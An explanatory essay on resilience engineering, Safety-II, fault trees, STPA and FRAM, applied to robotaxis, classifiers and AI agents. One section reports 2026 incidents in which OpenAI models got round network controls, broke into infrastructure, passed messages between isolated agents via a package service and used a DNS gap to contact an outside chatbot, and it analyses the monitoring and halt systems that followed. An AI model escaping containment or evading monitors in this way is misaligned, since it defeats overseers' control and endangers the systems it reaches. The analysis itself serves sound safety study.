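# Resilience engineering, Safety-II and FRAM in the analysis of AI systems

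## Fault trees, control structures and the study of everyday work

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety science that studies how organisations and their technology keep working when conditions change. Safety-II is the view, argued by the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel, that people should learn about safety from work that goes right as well as from accidents. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, is Hollnagel's technique for modelling how ordinary variation in many activities can combine to produce an unexpected outcome. These ideas developed in work on aircraft, power plants and hospitals, and researchers have since applied FRAM to automated driving, a hospital AI and AI coding agents.

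Part of the appeal is that a system containing a machine-learning model can cause harm even when no part of it has broken. On 20 December 2025 a power failure put out traffic signals across San Francisco, and Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that Waymo's self-driving taxis froze and caused traffic jams. The cars' software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it occasionally requests a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. However, so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some responses came late, which added to the congestion.

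The company says that no part of its taxi service failed during the city's power outage, though this is only its own account. On that account, each request was a precaution that the designers intended, and the trouble came from so many requests arriving at once. A commentary from Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, added that some taxis were blocking others. It argued that such a jam may be hard to clear if remote assistance treats each car as independent rather than as part of a broader system.

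### Hazards, accident models and sociotechnical systems

Safety engineers use "hazard" more narrowly than most people do. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss in the worst-case surroundings. A loss can involve anything the people concerned value, such as a life, a vehicle or a mission. In the handbook's example of a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is the hazard because the plant's engineers can do something about it, while the wind and the nearby city belong to the environment. A robotaxi stopped in a junction is a hazard in the same sense, because it may lead to a loss if it blocks an ambulance, even though it causes none on an empty street.

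An accident model is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. Every investigator has one, stated or not, and it affects what they look for. Bracco and Ivaldi (2023), in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, sort the models into three generations. In the oldest, which goes back to Herbert Heinrich's work in the 1930s, an accident is a row of falling dominoes, and removing any one of them prevents the injury. The second generation includes the "Swiss cheese" model, in which unsafe acts and weaknesses in the organisation line up like holes in successive slices. FRAM belongs to the third, whose models explain an accident by the interaction of many factors rather than a single line of causes. Bracco and Ivaldi don't consider the newest models best for every purpose, since a simple production line may need only a simple model. They also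 suspect that FRAM's diagrams, unlike the idea behind them, do little to help people understand how an accident unfolded.

A sociotechnical system consists of the people, organisations and technology that together produce an outcome. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the term to AI and uses the fatal crash of a Tesla near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 to show why it matters where an analyst draws the system's boundary. The car was on "Autopilot" and did not brake when a truck crossed its path. US investigators found that the automation was neither designed nor able to identify a crossing truck, and that its design let the driver disengage for long periods, in ways inconsistent with the manufacturer's guidance. An analyst who looked only for a defective component in the car would have found very little. The explanation includes the vision system's limits,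 the driver's habits, and the company's decision to allow the feature on roads where trucks cross.

### How a fault tree works

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks an unwanted event into combinations of lower-level failures, joined by AND and OR gates. The technique came out of American aerospace and missile programmes in the 1960s. The nuclear industry took up this kind of analysis after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a standard manual, the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981). *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that a calculation early in the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back, and that this discouraged NASA from further calculations of this kind until after the Challenger accident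 in 1986.

A fault tree for a hospital ward lit by mains power, with a diesel generator as backup, might have the unwanted event "the ward goes dark" at the top. The ward goes dark if the mains fail AND the backup fails to take over. The backup fails to take over if the generator does not start OR the switch that connects it sticks. This completes the tree, which has two gates, the AND and the OR. The analyst builds it from the top down, adding only the immediate causes at each level, and stops at events that need no further explanation.

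The tree shows that two combinations are enough to darken the ward: mains and generator, or mains and switch. Engineers call these the minimal cut sets. Suppose that on a given day the mains fail with probability 0.01, the generator would not start with probability 0.02, and the switch would stick with probability 0.001. If the three are independent, then

P(dark) ≈ (0.01 × 0.02) + (0.01 × 0.001) = 0.00021,

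or about one day in 4,800. The generator accounts for some 95% of that, so money spent on a better switch would be money largely wasted. This sort of ranking is much of what engineers want from the method. The sum does depend on independence, though. A flood that reaches both the mains intake and the generator would make it far too optimistic, and analysts have to add such common causes to the tree by hand.

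A fault tree shows how a system can fail, and every event in it either happens or does not. Stamatelatos and colleagues give two practical reasons for focusing on failure. It is easier to agree that a crash is a failure than to agree on whether an aircraft that flies a little lower and slower than planned is a success. There are also usually fewer ways to fail than to succeed, so the analyst has less to draw. For example, three fault trees gave an overview of the whole Minuteman missile system.

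A fault tree can contain more than broken parts, though critics sometimes write as if it could not. Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish a failure from a fault, which is a wider term. If a drawbridge opens because its attendant gives the command at the wrong moment, the bridge has not failed, since it is supposed to open on command, but the event is a fault and can go into the tree. The more serious limitation is that somebody has to think of the untimely command beforehand and write it down as a yes-or-no event. A tree covers one top event and only those contributing faults that its analyst judged realistic. An analyst would have needed some imagination to draw the branch for San Francisco, where every individual request was harmless and what mattered was how many were waiting.

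### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the American engineer Nancy Leveson's method for finding control actions that are unsafe in some context, and why they might occur. Its motivating cases are losses in which every part met its requirements. The legs of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. The software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. In another case, in Washington state, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When a ferry carrying the cars moved, the device disabled them, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

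Leveson and Thomas conclude that engineers should treat safety as a control problem, which means keeping the behaviour of the whole system within limits. Their analysis has four steps, and their worked example is an aircraft's wheel brakes.

1. The analysts settle which losses count, such as injury to people or damage to the aircraft, and name the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground.
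2. They draw the control structure, a diagram with commands running downward and feedback running upward. The flight crew arm or switch off a brake control unit, the unit commands the brakes, and signals such as wheel speed and weight on the wheels come back up. Every controller, human or software, acts on a "process model", meaning its current representation of the thing it controls.
3. They go through the commands one at a time and look for unsafe control actions, which come in four kinds. The command may be missing when the aircraft needs it (no braking after landing). It may come when it does harm (braking during a normal take-off), or come too early, too late or out of order. Or it may stop too soon or go on too long.
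4. They write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a correct command could fail to take effect. On a wet runway, for instance, the wheels may skim over the water and turn too slowly. The unit's process model then still has the aircraft in the air, and the unit does not brake.

In that last scenario, the wheel sensors can be accurate and the software can follow its specification exactly. STPA also covers component failures, as one of several kinds of cause examined in its fourth step. It doesn't produce a probability. It is a worst-case analysis, so an unsafe control action stays on the list even when the design already includes a safeguard against it.

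Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA has found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, for less time and money. This is a strong claim from the method's developers, who support it mainly with workshop presentations. Evidence from the AI industry is more mixed. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners who assess the social and ethical risks of machine-learning products, and showed them both STPA and an older method that scores each possible failure by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. The interviews suggested that either method could bring useful structure to the work but would be hard to fit into the companies' pace.

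### Machine-learning models and AI agents

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure has adjusted to fit example data. To make a vision model that separates stop signs from billboards, engineers collect labelled pictures and use training to find parameters that label most of them correctly, rather than writing the rule themselves.

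This leaves the model without a complete specification of correct behaviour. An engineer can specify that the brake unit must brake within so many seconds of touchdown, and then check that it does. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that data specify the correct behaviour of a machine-learning component, and that nobody can collect data for every possible input, such as every camera image paired with every laser scan. Engineers therefore assume smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. This often works, but training can also lead a model to rely on an accidental regularity. For example, a system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

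Changes after deployment widen the gap. A medical imaging model trained at a university hospital may be used elsewhere on a very different mix of patients, and its error rate rises if cases that were rare in training become common. New kinds of object will appear on public roads however large the training set was. The National Academies report concludes that perception systems built this way will never be perfect and that designers have to plan for their errors.

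This makes it hard to say what it would mean for such a component to break. When the bear detector labels a dog in the snow as a bear, its parameters are intact and the computation has run as built. An analyst can still write "model gives wrong label" at the bottom of a fault tree, but the gates cannot be used to predict when that will happen, and an error rate measured on one population may not hold for the next. STPA is more useful here because its hazards refer to the whole system and do not depend on a specification of the model. In the fourth step, however, the analyst still has to explain why the wrong output occurred, and for a large neural network, often nobody knows in detail.

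An AI agent is a system in which a machine-learning model, now usually a large language model, chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out through other software, using the result of each action to choose the next. A coding agent, for example, edits files, runs the tests, and edits again based on the results. An analyst can list and examine the handful of commands that the brake unit in the aircraft example has, but an agent that can run arbitrary commands on a computer has no comparable list unless its designers impose one.

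### From human error to resilience engineering

Hollnagel and the American researcher David Woods came to these questions from psychology. Both had studied how operators work with automated equipment, and in a 1983 paper they argued for analysing the operator and the machine as a single cognitive system. The prevailing approach separated the two and looked for the human error. *Introduction to FRAM*, a page on the method's website, describes three stages in thinking about accidents. Investigators first saw people as fallible machines whose mistakes were the root cause of accidents. During the 1990s they came to attribute the mistakes to working conditions and pressures. The third stage, which the page associates with resilience engineering, was the recognition that successes and failures both arise from everyday performance. This is the movement's own account, and the stages were probably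 less distinct than it suggests.

An example from Leveson and Thomas illustrates this change of view. The rudder pedals of a flight simulator in Austria kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. They broke because the simulator did not reproduce the small dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop. Pilots braked as they do every day in a real cockpit, waiting for that dip, and when it didn't come they pressed harder and longer. Blaming or retraining the pilots, or buying stronger pedals, would have left the flaw in the simulator.

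Hollnagel published a first version of FRAM in the 2004 book *Barriers and Accident Prevention*, where the acronym stood for Functional Resonance Accident Model. That October, fourteen safety researchers met in Söderköping, Sweden, for the first symposium on resilience engineering. Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson edited the volume that followed in 2006, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*, so Leveson, who developed STPA, was involved in the field from the start. Hollnagel's 2012 book on FRAM presented it as a method of analysis, no longer only a model of accidents, and *Safety-I and Safety-II* set out the wider argument in 2014.

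STPA and FRAM therefore have a common origin, and both rest on the objection that chains of failures explain too little. In STPA, the analyst starts from losses and works back to the commands that could cause them, whereas in FRAM the analyst first describes the activities that make up normal work, including the adjustments people make to get it done, and then considers how variations in those activities might combine. FRAM requires interviews and observation, which are slow, and the result is usually qualitative, with no probabilities. Whether it is worth the extra work for AI systems depends on what an analyst learns from it that a fault tree or an STPA would have missed.

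## What resilience means in resilience engineering

Resilience is a system's ability to keep functioning as required under both expected and unexpected conditions. The "system" is usually an organisation together with its technology, such as a hospital ward or an airline, rather than a single device. In everyday English the word suggests recovering from a setback, and the field began with a similar meaning. In the 2006 volume that followed the Söderköping meeting, Hollnagel described resilience as the ability to maintain or regain a stable state, so that an organisation could carry on after a major mishap or under continuous stress.

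Hollnagel (2010) widened the definition to describe a system that can adjust its functioning "prior to, during, or following changes and disturbances", and so sustain the operations it has to perform. This includes preparation. A hospital that calls in extra nurses before a forecast heatwave performs resiliently even if the heatwave misses the city, whereas under the 2006 wording there is nothing yet to recover from. The definition also covers expected conditions, so resilience is no longer limited to crises. By 2018 Hollnagel was describing it as the way people cope with everyday situations, large and small, by adjusting what they do. He had also come to prefer the term "resilient performance", and *Advancing Resilient Performance* (Nemeth and Hollnagel, 2022) opens with a chapter on the change from "resilience" to that term.

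Resilience differs from safety as most people define it. Hollnagel's *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* points out that the usual definitions all emphasise avoiding unwanted outcomes. An airline that cancelled every flight would avoid every crash, but it would not be resilient, because it would have stopped doing its job.

The wide definition covers good performance in all conditions, so it is hard to name any competent management that it excludes. It also doesn't settle who decides what a system must do. For example, when Waymo's taxis stopped at junctions in San Francisco where the traffic lights were out, the passengers needed them to finish the trip, while the city mainly needed them out of the way.

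### The four potentials and the Resilience Assessment Grid

Hollnagel divides resilience into four abilities, which he later called potentials: to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. The Resilience Assessment Grid (RAG), originally the Resilience Analysis Grid, is a set of questions about each ability.

| Potential | What it deals with | Typical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | What is happening now | Which events has the organisation prepared for? How soon can a full response begin, how long can it last, and what ends it? |
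| Monitor | What could soon become a threat | Which indicators do people watch, and why those? How long does a change take to reach someone who can act? |
| Learn | What has already happened | Which events do people investigate, and do these include successes? Who checks that a lesson has changed the work? |
| Anticipate | What may happen beyond current operations | How far ahead do managers look, and how often? What do they assume about the future? |

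Anticipation is the potential that people most easily confuse with something they already do, namely conventional risk assessment. Hollnagel (2010), in *Introduction to the RAG*, says that anticipation also covers changes that could help the organisation, such as a new technology or a shift in what customers want. He also warns that choosing good early indicators for monitoring takes a sound understanding of how the organisation works. Without it, people tend to pick indicators that merely correlate with safety. For example, the number of completed training courses is easy to count but may have little to do with how staff handle an emergency.

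To use the grid, an analyst first rewrites the questions for the organisation concerned. People who know the work then answer them and rate each item on a scale, and the analyst plots the ratings on a radar chart, a diagram with one spoke per item. Hollnagel's chapter *RAG – towards a model of resilient performance* describes the result as a snapshot and says that nobody should use the questions without adapting them. The potentials need not matter equally. A fire brigade depends more on responding than on anticipating, while a sales organisation may need both.

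Much of the work has been rewriting the questions. *Using the resilience assessment grid*, which describes a version for hospitals, found the original questions high-level and abstract. At a nuclear plant, the operators believed that predefined procedures could handle any anomaly and were reluctant to discuss improvising, so the researchers changed the questionnaire to ask about particular classes of anomaly. They also put the questions about responding and monitoring mainly to the operators, and those about learning and anticipating to the safety staff who write the procedures. The operators' reluctance is also informative, because an organisation whose staff don't expect surprises has probably not prepared for them.

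### Woods's four senses of the word

David Woods, the other founder whose definition people often cite, thought researchers were using "resilience" to mean four different things, and he separated them in a 2015 article.

- Rebound is recovery after a disruption, as when a city restores its power supply after a storm.
- Robustness is the ability to absorb disturbances that the designers anticipated, as when a sea wall holds back a flood of the height its builders planned for.
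- Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when events go past the limits of the design.
- Sustained adaptability is the ability to go on adapting over years, as technology, staff and demands change.

Woods considers rebound the least useful of these for an engineer. Whether a city recovers from a storm depends on the crews, spare parts and working relationships it had beforehand, so an engineer who wants better recovery has to work on those.

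A queue shows how graceful extensibility works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people answer requests from a fleet of robotaxis and each clears 30 an hour. Together they can clear 300 an hour, and on a normal day 240 arrive each hour. A blackout raises this to 400, so the backlog grows by 100 an hour. After two hours, 200 requests are waiting and a new one will wait 40 minutes. If the company hires five more people, the team can clear 450 an hour and is robust against this blackout, but a larger one that produces 600 requests an hour would still overwhelm it.

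Extra staff raise the limit but don't remove it. Graceful extensibility concerns what the team does as it nears that limit. A team that has it notices the queue lengthening while there is still time to act, and calls in colleagues from another city, tells waiting cars to park instead of standing in the junction, or suspends a check that the cars can do without. A brittle team works normally up to 300 requests an hour and then collapses.

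Woods's theory starts from the claim that every unit in a system, whether a person, a team or a machine, can handle only a limited range of events, and that events outside that range will sooner or later occur. Each unit therefore needs a way to tell that it is nearing its limit, and neighbouring units that can add to its capacity. Each unit also has only its own view of the situation, so its estimate of how much capacity the others have left goes out of date unless somebody keeps checking.

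He describes three common ways in which such systems fail, and the San Francisco blackout fits all of them fairly well. A system can run out of capacity because problems arrive faster than it can handle them, as the confirmation requests did. Its units can work at cross-purposes, each doing something that makes sense locally but hinders the others, as when the taxis blocked one another. It can also keep a habit that no longer suits its circumstances. Waymo said afterwards that the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment, when it was especially cautious, and that it was adjusting them to its current scale.

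Hollnagel's and Woods's accounts of resilience differ mainly in emphasis. Hollnagel includes everyday performance. Woods focuses mostly on surprise, which makes his concept narrower and easier to distinguish from good engineering in general.

### Reliability, robustness and a classifier that nobody watches

Reliability is the probability that something performs its function, without failing, for a given time under stated conditions. If a pump fails at a constant rate λ, its reliability over a time t is

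R(t) = e^(−λt).

If a system fails once per 10,000 hours on average, its chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. This formula works only because someone has stated the conditions. Resilience has no equivalent formula because it also covers how a system performs under conditions that nobody stated.

In machine learning, robustness means stable accuracy under changed inputs. Engineers measure it in two main ways. They may add noise, blur or fog to test images and report the average accuracy. Or they may report worst-case accuracy, counting an image as correct only if the model correctly labels every altered version within some distance ε of the original. Both also measure robustness in Woods's sense, because the engineer has chosen the disturbance in advance.

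A system can do well in tests and rarely break down yet be far from resilient, as in this invented example of a waste-sorting plant. A camera and a classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories) sort objects on a belt into paper, glass, metal and plastic. The model labels 97% of test images correctly, and 96% when engineers add noise to imitate a dusty lens. The computer it runs on almost never fails. Then people start throwing away disposable vapes, which contain lithium batteries. The model has no category for vapes, so it labels most of them "plastic" and the belt carries them to the shredder, where the crushed batteries can catch fire.

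None of the plant's figures would show this. The test images contain no vapes, so test accuracy stays at 97%, or 96% with noise. If one object in 2,000 is a vape, accuracy on the real belt falls by at most 0.05 percentage points, which nobody would notice. The classifier is still robust and reliable, even though the plant is about to have a fire.

Now suppose that a worker beside the belt has time to watch it, the authority to stop it, and someone to tell. The worker sees the vapes, stops the belt and sets them aside, and within a few weeks the engineers have added a fifth category. The model was the same when the vapes arrived, but this plant can monitor, respond and learn. It would probably also cope better with next year's new object, even with a model that scored 93% under noise.

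Engineers can build detectors that flag inputs unlike the training data, and a good one might have caught the vapes. It would extend the plant's monitoring, but the plant would benefit only if somebody read the flags, worked out what the objects were and decided where they should go.

Frameworks for AI tend to combine these notions. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, treats robustness as part of being "valid and reliable" and puts resilience under a separate heading with security. It describes resilience as withstanding unexpected events, degrading gracefully, and returning to normal function afterwards. These are close to three of Woods's four senses, and they require different evidence. A test with noisy images gives some evidence of whether a system can withstand a disturbance, but none of whether anyone will notice a new kind of input.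 A developer could therefore report the image test under "resilience" without examining the rest. The framework usefully applies the word to both the AI system and the surroundings in which people use it.

### OpenAI's training pauses and halt system

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused training of advanced models after its models got past their restrictions. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it controls its most capable models from training to release. Sorting these measures under Hollnagel's four potentials is an interpretation from outside OpenAI.

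In July, OpenAI models got round the controls on their internet access during an internal test of hacking ability, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a summary of the account by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The models broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages through a service for distributing software packages. That service became unstable and stopped working on 4 July, and OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day.

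In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold.

The next escape was on 20 September. An agent in training was working on a search task when it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*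 (2026) discusses the delay alongside a push by US lawmakers for AI "kill switches". OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

Monitoring worked best of the four potentials that day. OpenAI had rebuilt its monitoring over the summer. Before then, it had left some runs with tool access unmonitored. The new system checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI aimed to get an alert within 30 minutes, and the September alert came in half that time.

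Responding was much weaker. Under the August rules, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If those rules applied to the September alert, the run went on about two hours too long. The RAG's questions about responding should expose this sort of gap, because they cover how soon an effective response can begin and how the organisation checks that it is ready.

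OpenAI later responded with a central halt system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that connects every research job in which a model produces output and stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function into a program, as 日本時事新聞 explains. If Control Room goes down, the models' output stops too, which is a clear improvement on a shutdown that can fail without stopping anything. However, the 35 seconds start from the decision, so a faster switch would have saved little time if staff spent most of those two and a half hours working out what was happening. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This matters more for a repeat of September, provided that the automatic stop works.

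The evidence on learning is mixed. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help investigate the July incident, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports. After September, OpenAI added blocking in two independent layers. It says it investigates any safeguard failure, harmful or not, and any employee can propose an incident for publication. But in August it had already described network controls designed so that one compromised job or service would not by itself give access to the internet, and a month later an agent got out through DNS. After July, OpenAI seems to have closed only the routes people knew about. The learning it describes also starts mostly from failures, a habit Safety-II is meant to correct.

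OpenAI practises anticipation by having groups of its strongest models continually attack the isolation to find gaps before a model in training does. On 7 August it decided that its coming model Astra might have critical hacking capabilities, and tightened monitoring before any release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It concedes that the arguments in such documentation are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

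In Woods's terms, most of this is robustness. OpenAI now expects escape, and the halt system is its prepared response. The company's response in July, when it had no plan that fitted, was closer to graceful extensibility. It stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, fairly quickly restored a limited and more secure way to run code, and then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. It could do this because stopping a training run wastes time and money but endangers nobody. A robotaxi fleet is in a harder position because stopped cars can be a hazard, as they were in San Francisco.

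### Whether anyone can measure resilience beforehand

Critics object that people recognise resilience only after the event. When an organisation comes through a crisis, observers call it resilient, then cite its resilience as the reason it came through. This reasoning is circular, and it ignores luck. If the September agent had been doing something worse than consulting a chatbot, observers would have judged the same two and a half hours very differently.

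Hollnagel accepts part of this. In *RAG – The Resilience Analysis Grid*, he says that resilience is something a system does, rather than something it has, and that counting accidents therefore cannot measure it. There is also a statistical reason to distrust such counts. A plant with a 5% chance of a serious accident each year has a 60% chance of going ten years without one. A much safer plant, with a 1% chance each year, has a 90% chance. Ten years without a serious accident are only about one and a half times as likely at the safer plant, so such a record is weak evidence of which plant is safer.

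He proposes measuring the potentials instead, much as a town can judge its fire brigade by its crews, engines and drills without waiting for a fire. In his chapter *RAG – the resilience assessment grid*, Hollnagel admits that an organisation may fail to realise its potentials when it needs them. For example, OpenAI had an automatic shutdown mechanism on 20 September, and an assessor who only confirmed that it existed would have scored the company too highly.

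Another weakness of the RAG as a measurement is that its ratings are people's opinions of their own organisation. To find out whether high scores predict good performance in a crisis, researchers would need records of many organisations in many crises, and crises are rare. Without those records, Hollnagel's complaint about indicators that merely correlate with safety could apply to his own grid. The best defence of the grid is that he intends it for an organisation to rate itself, work on its weak points and rate itself again later, which doesn't require comparing its scores with anyone else's. That use is reasonable, but it would not help a regulator who wanted to know which of two AI developers was better prepared.

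Drills give stronger evidence. OpenAI can test its 35-second figure at any time by ordering a halt and timing it, and it could test the whole response by staging an escape without warning the people on duty. But someone has to think of the event first, so a drill measures preparation for foreseeable trouble better than it measures graceful extensibility.

Woods's theory suggests watching how a system behaves near its limits in everyday work. The invented robotaxi team runs at 80% of its capacity on a normal day, which its manager can see without waiting for a blackout. On the few days a month when the load passes 95%, the manager can also record how soon people notice, whom they call, and how long help takes to arrive. These small surprises are common enough to count, but they may be a poor guide to a large one, because the team can borrow staff from another city on a busy Friday, while in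 a regional blackout that city may need them itself.

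## Safety-II and the case for studying what goes right

In what Hollnagel calls Safety-II, a manager learns from how a team copes on an ordinary busy Friday, without waiting for a blackout. He contrasts this with Safety-I, his name for what he considers the usual view of safety. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) compares the two for readers in health care.

In Safety-I, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong. Accidents happen because a device, a procedure or a person has failed, so safety staff look for the failed part and repair it or add a barrier. People count mainly as a hazard, because they are the most variable part of the system. In Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right. Work goes right because people adjust it to the conditions they find, so people count mainly as a resource. An investigator first finds out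 how the job usually succeeds, then asks why it didn't this time.

The two definitions lead people to collect different evidence, even though reducing failures also increases successes. If the nurses on a ward give 10,000 doses of medicine and 9,999 are right, a Safety-I investigator studies the one wrong dose, while a Safety-II researcher also spends a few days on the ward watching nurses give the ordinary ones.

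### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Work-as-imagined is work as procedures, designers or managers describe it, while work-as-done is what people actually do under real conditions. Hollnagel and colleagues trace the confidence in written procedures to the time-and-motion studies of early twentieth-century factories, in which analysts broke a job into steps and looked for the best way to do each one. They doubt that this approach suits a hospital. A guideline on headache or asthma can be fifty pages long, and an emergency doctor who read and applied all of it for every such patient would have almost no time left for treatment.

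Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel (2015), in *Where the rubber meets the road*, describe a gap of this kind at a Danish hospital, where the intensive care unit and a medical ward disagreed about transfers. The ward's staff thought patients were arriving before they had recovered enough, and the unit's staff thought the ward prepared too little for them. A draft guideline meant to settle the disagreement required a doctor and a nurse from each department to meet at short notice.

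Clinicians from both sides then spent 90 minutes turning the guideline into a FRAM model. The model showed how much depended on that meeting. For example, the ward needed information from the meeting to brief its staff, and the meeting would achieve little unless somebody had first collected the patient's data and checked the medication. The clinicians decided that the meeting was unrealistic and began to consider other solutions. They also found that nothing in the guideline served its main purpose of making patients and their relatives feel secure about the move.

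If the hospital had adopted the draft, the staff would probably have moved patients without the meeting, perhaps after a phone call, and most transfers would likely have gone well. After the first transfer that went badly, an investigator who checked the guideline would have found that the staff had skipped the meeting, and might have called this the cause, even though they had also skipped it before the transfers that went well.

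The gap can also hide things that keep patients safe. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) retells an anecdote about a hospital secretary who used a personal checklist to check patients' blood-thinning treatment around the time of surgery. Although this was not formally part of the job, the secretary phoned the doctors if a plan looked unusual to ask whether they had meant it. A manager who automated the secretary's official duties could remove this check without learning that it existed.

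Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, objects that the distinction is old, because analysts have used techniques such as task analysis to compare planned and actual work since the 1960s. This is a fair point about who deserves credit, but it doesn't affect whether the gap between planned and actual work matters.

### The argument for Safety-II

The case for Safety-II can be put as four claims:

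1. Successes and failures come from the same everyday adjustments.
2. Successes vastly outnumber failures.
3. Failures alone therefore teach little.
4. So organisations become safer by strengthening whatever makes work succeed.

Verhagen and colleagues describe how staff in a crowded emergency department adjust their work by ordering tests early, switching between patients while they wait for results, and using an assessment unit to free up space. Because time and information are limited, these adjustments are approximate, but they are usually good enough. Occasionally one turns out badly, perhaps because a patient gets worse in the assessment unit, where fewer people are watching. In Hollnagel's view, this outcome needs no special cause, because the staff did what they always do in conditions that happened not to suit it.

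The first claim is true of some accidents but not all. Studying everyday adjustments would not explain why a bearing wore out or how an attacker logged in with a stolen password. Hollnagel and colleagues accept that some adverse outcomes come from failures and malfunctions, and even that most adverse events are simple enough for familiar methods. They think the remainder is growing, but they don't quantify it.

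Leveson (2020) makes a stronger objection to studying what goes right in *Safety III*, using the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car ahead. Investigators already know why drivers usually stop in time, because engineers designed the brakes and instructors taught the drivers. They need to know what was different on this occasion, so studying the thousands of successful stops looks like a waste of time.

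Investigators can't tell what was different about a failure unless they know what the successes were like. Suppose they review 20 medication errors and find that the nurse had been interrupted in 16 of them. If nurses are interrupted on 80% of all rounds, 16 out of 20 is what we would expect if interruptions had no effect on errors. If they are interrupted on only 20% of rounds, an error is 16 times as likely on an interrupted round as on an uninterrupted one. The files on the 20 errors would be the same in both cases. Unlike in a braking system, nobody designed most of the details of work on a hospital ward, so investigators have to study the rounds that go well to learn what they are like.

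### How much a success can teach

Hollnagel and colleagues use a failure rate of one in 10,000 to illustrate how much more often things go right than wrong. At that rate, investigators who study only failures ignore 9,999 of every 10,000 cases. The imbalance is smaller in hospitals, where harm affects a few percent of inpatients, or up to 10% by some counts.

Cooper replies that even a small failure rate can mean many deaths. In 2019, 5,333 of about 125 million American workers died from injuries at work. If only 99.9% had survived, 125,000 would have died. This is a good argument against being satisfied with a high success rate, but a weaker one against Safety-II, whose supporters want to study successes and don't propose to tolerate failures.

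A better objection is that 9,999 successes may contain very little information. If an engineer doesn't know whether a process fails once in 1,000 attempts or once in 10,000, a single failure multiplies the odds in favour of the worse rate by ten. A single success moves the odds the other way by less than 0.1%, so it takes about 2,600 successes to cancel one failure. Leveson similarly argues that engineers learn almost nothing from the millions of structures that stay up, but a great deal from one that falls.

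That calculation assumes the engineer records only whether each attempt succeeded. A researcher who watches the work sees much more, such as which checks people skip, how often they run short of time, and who notices when something is wrong. So the case for Safety-II depends on looking at how people succeeded, because even a large count of successes adds little.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from successes. In one of Leveson's examples, a husband always fills the car's tank before he comes home, so his wife stops checking the gauge. One day he doesn't, and she is stranded. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) gives a more serious example, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. Hospitals used it hundreds of times before a design flaw, combined with a change in how operators worked, led to a massive overdose. People often find out where the limit of safe behaviour lies only by crossing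 it. Crossing it doesn't always cause an accident, so they may cross it many times and conclude that what they are doing is safe.

Another of her cases, from a hospital, gives some support to both sides. A nurse did not give patients a certain drug before surgery, which did no harm in the operations the hospital usually performed. Then the hospital introduced a new operation that required the drug. Nobody told the nurse, the electronic record did not specify who was responsible, and everyone involved thought somebody else was giving it. The same thing happened three times before investigators worked out why. Past success had made the omission look safe, as Leveson would expect. But the explanation lay in how staff normally handed patients over, which a Safety-II researcher could have studied before anyone came to harm. That researcher would still have seen nothing wrong without knowing that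 the new operation required the drug.

### Frequent events and rare catastrophes

Hollnagel and colleagues advise organisations to choose which events to study by frequency rather than severity. Small, frequent events are easier to understand and change, and their combined harm can exceed that of a rare disaster.

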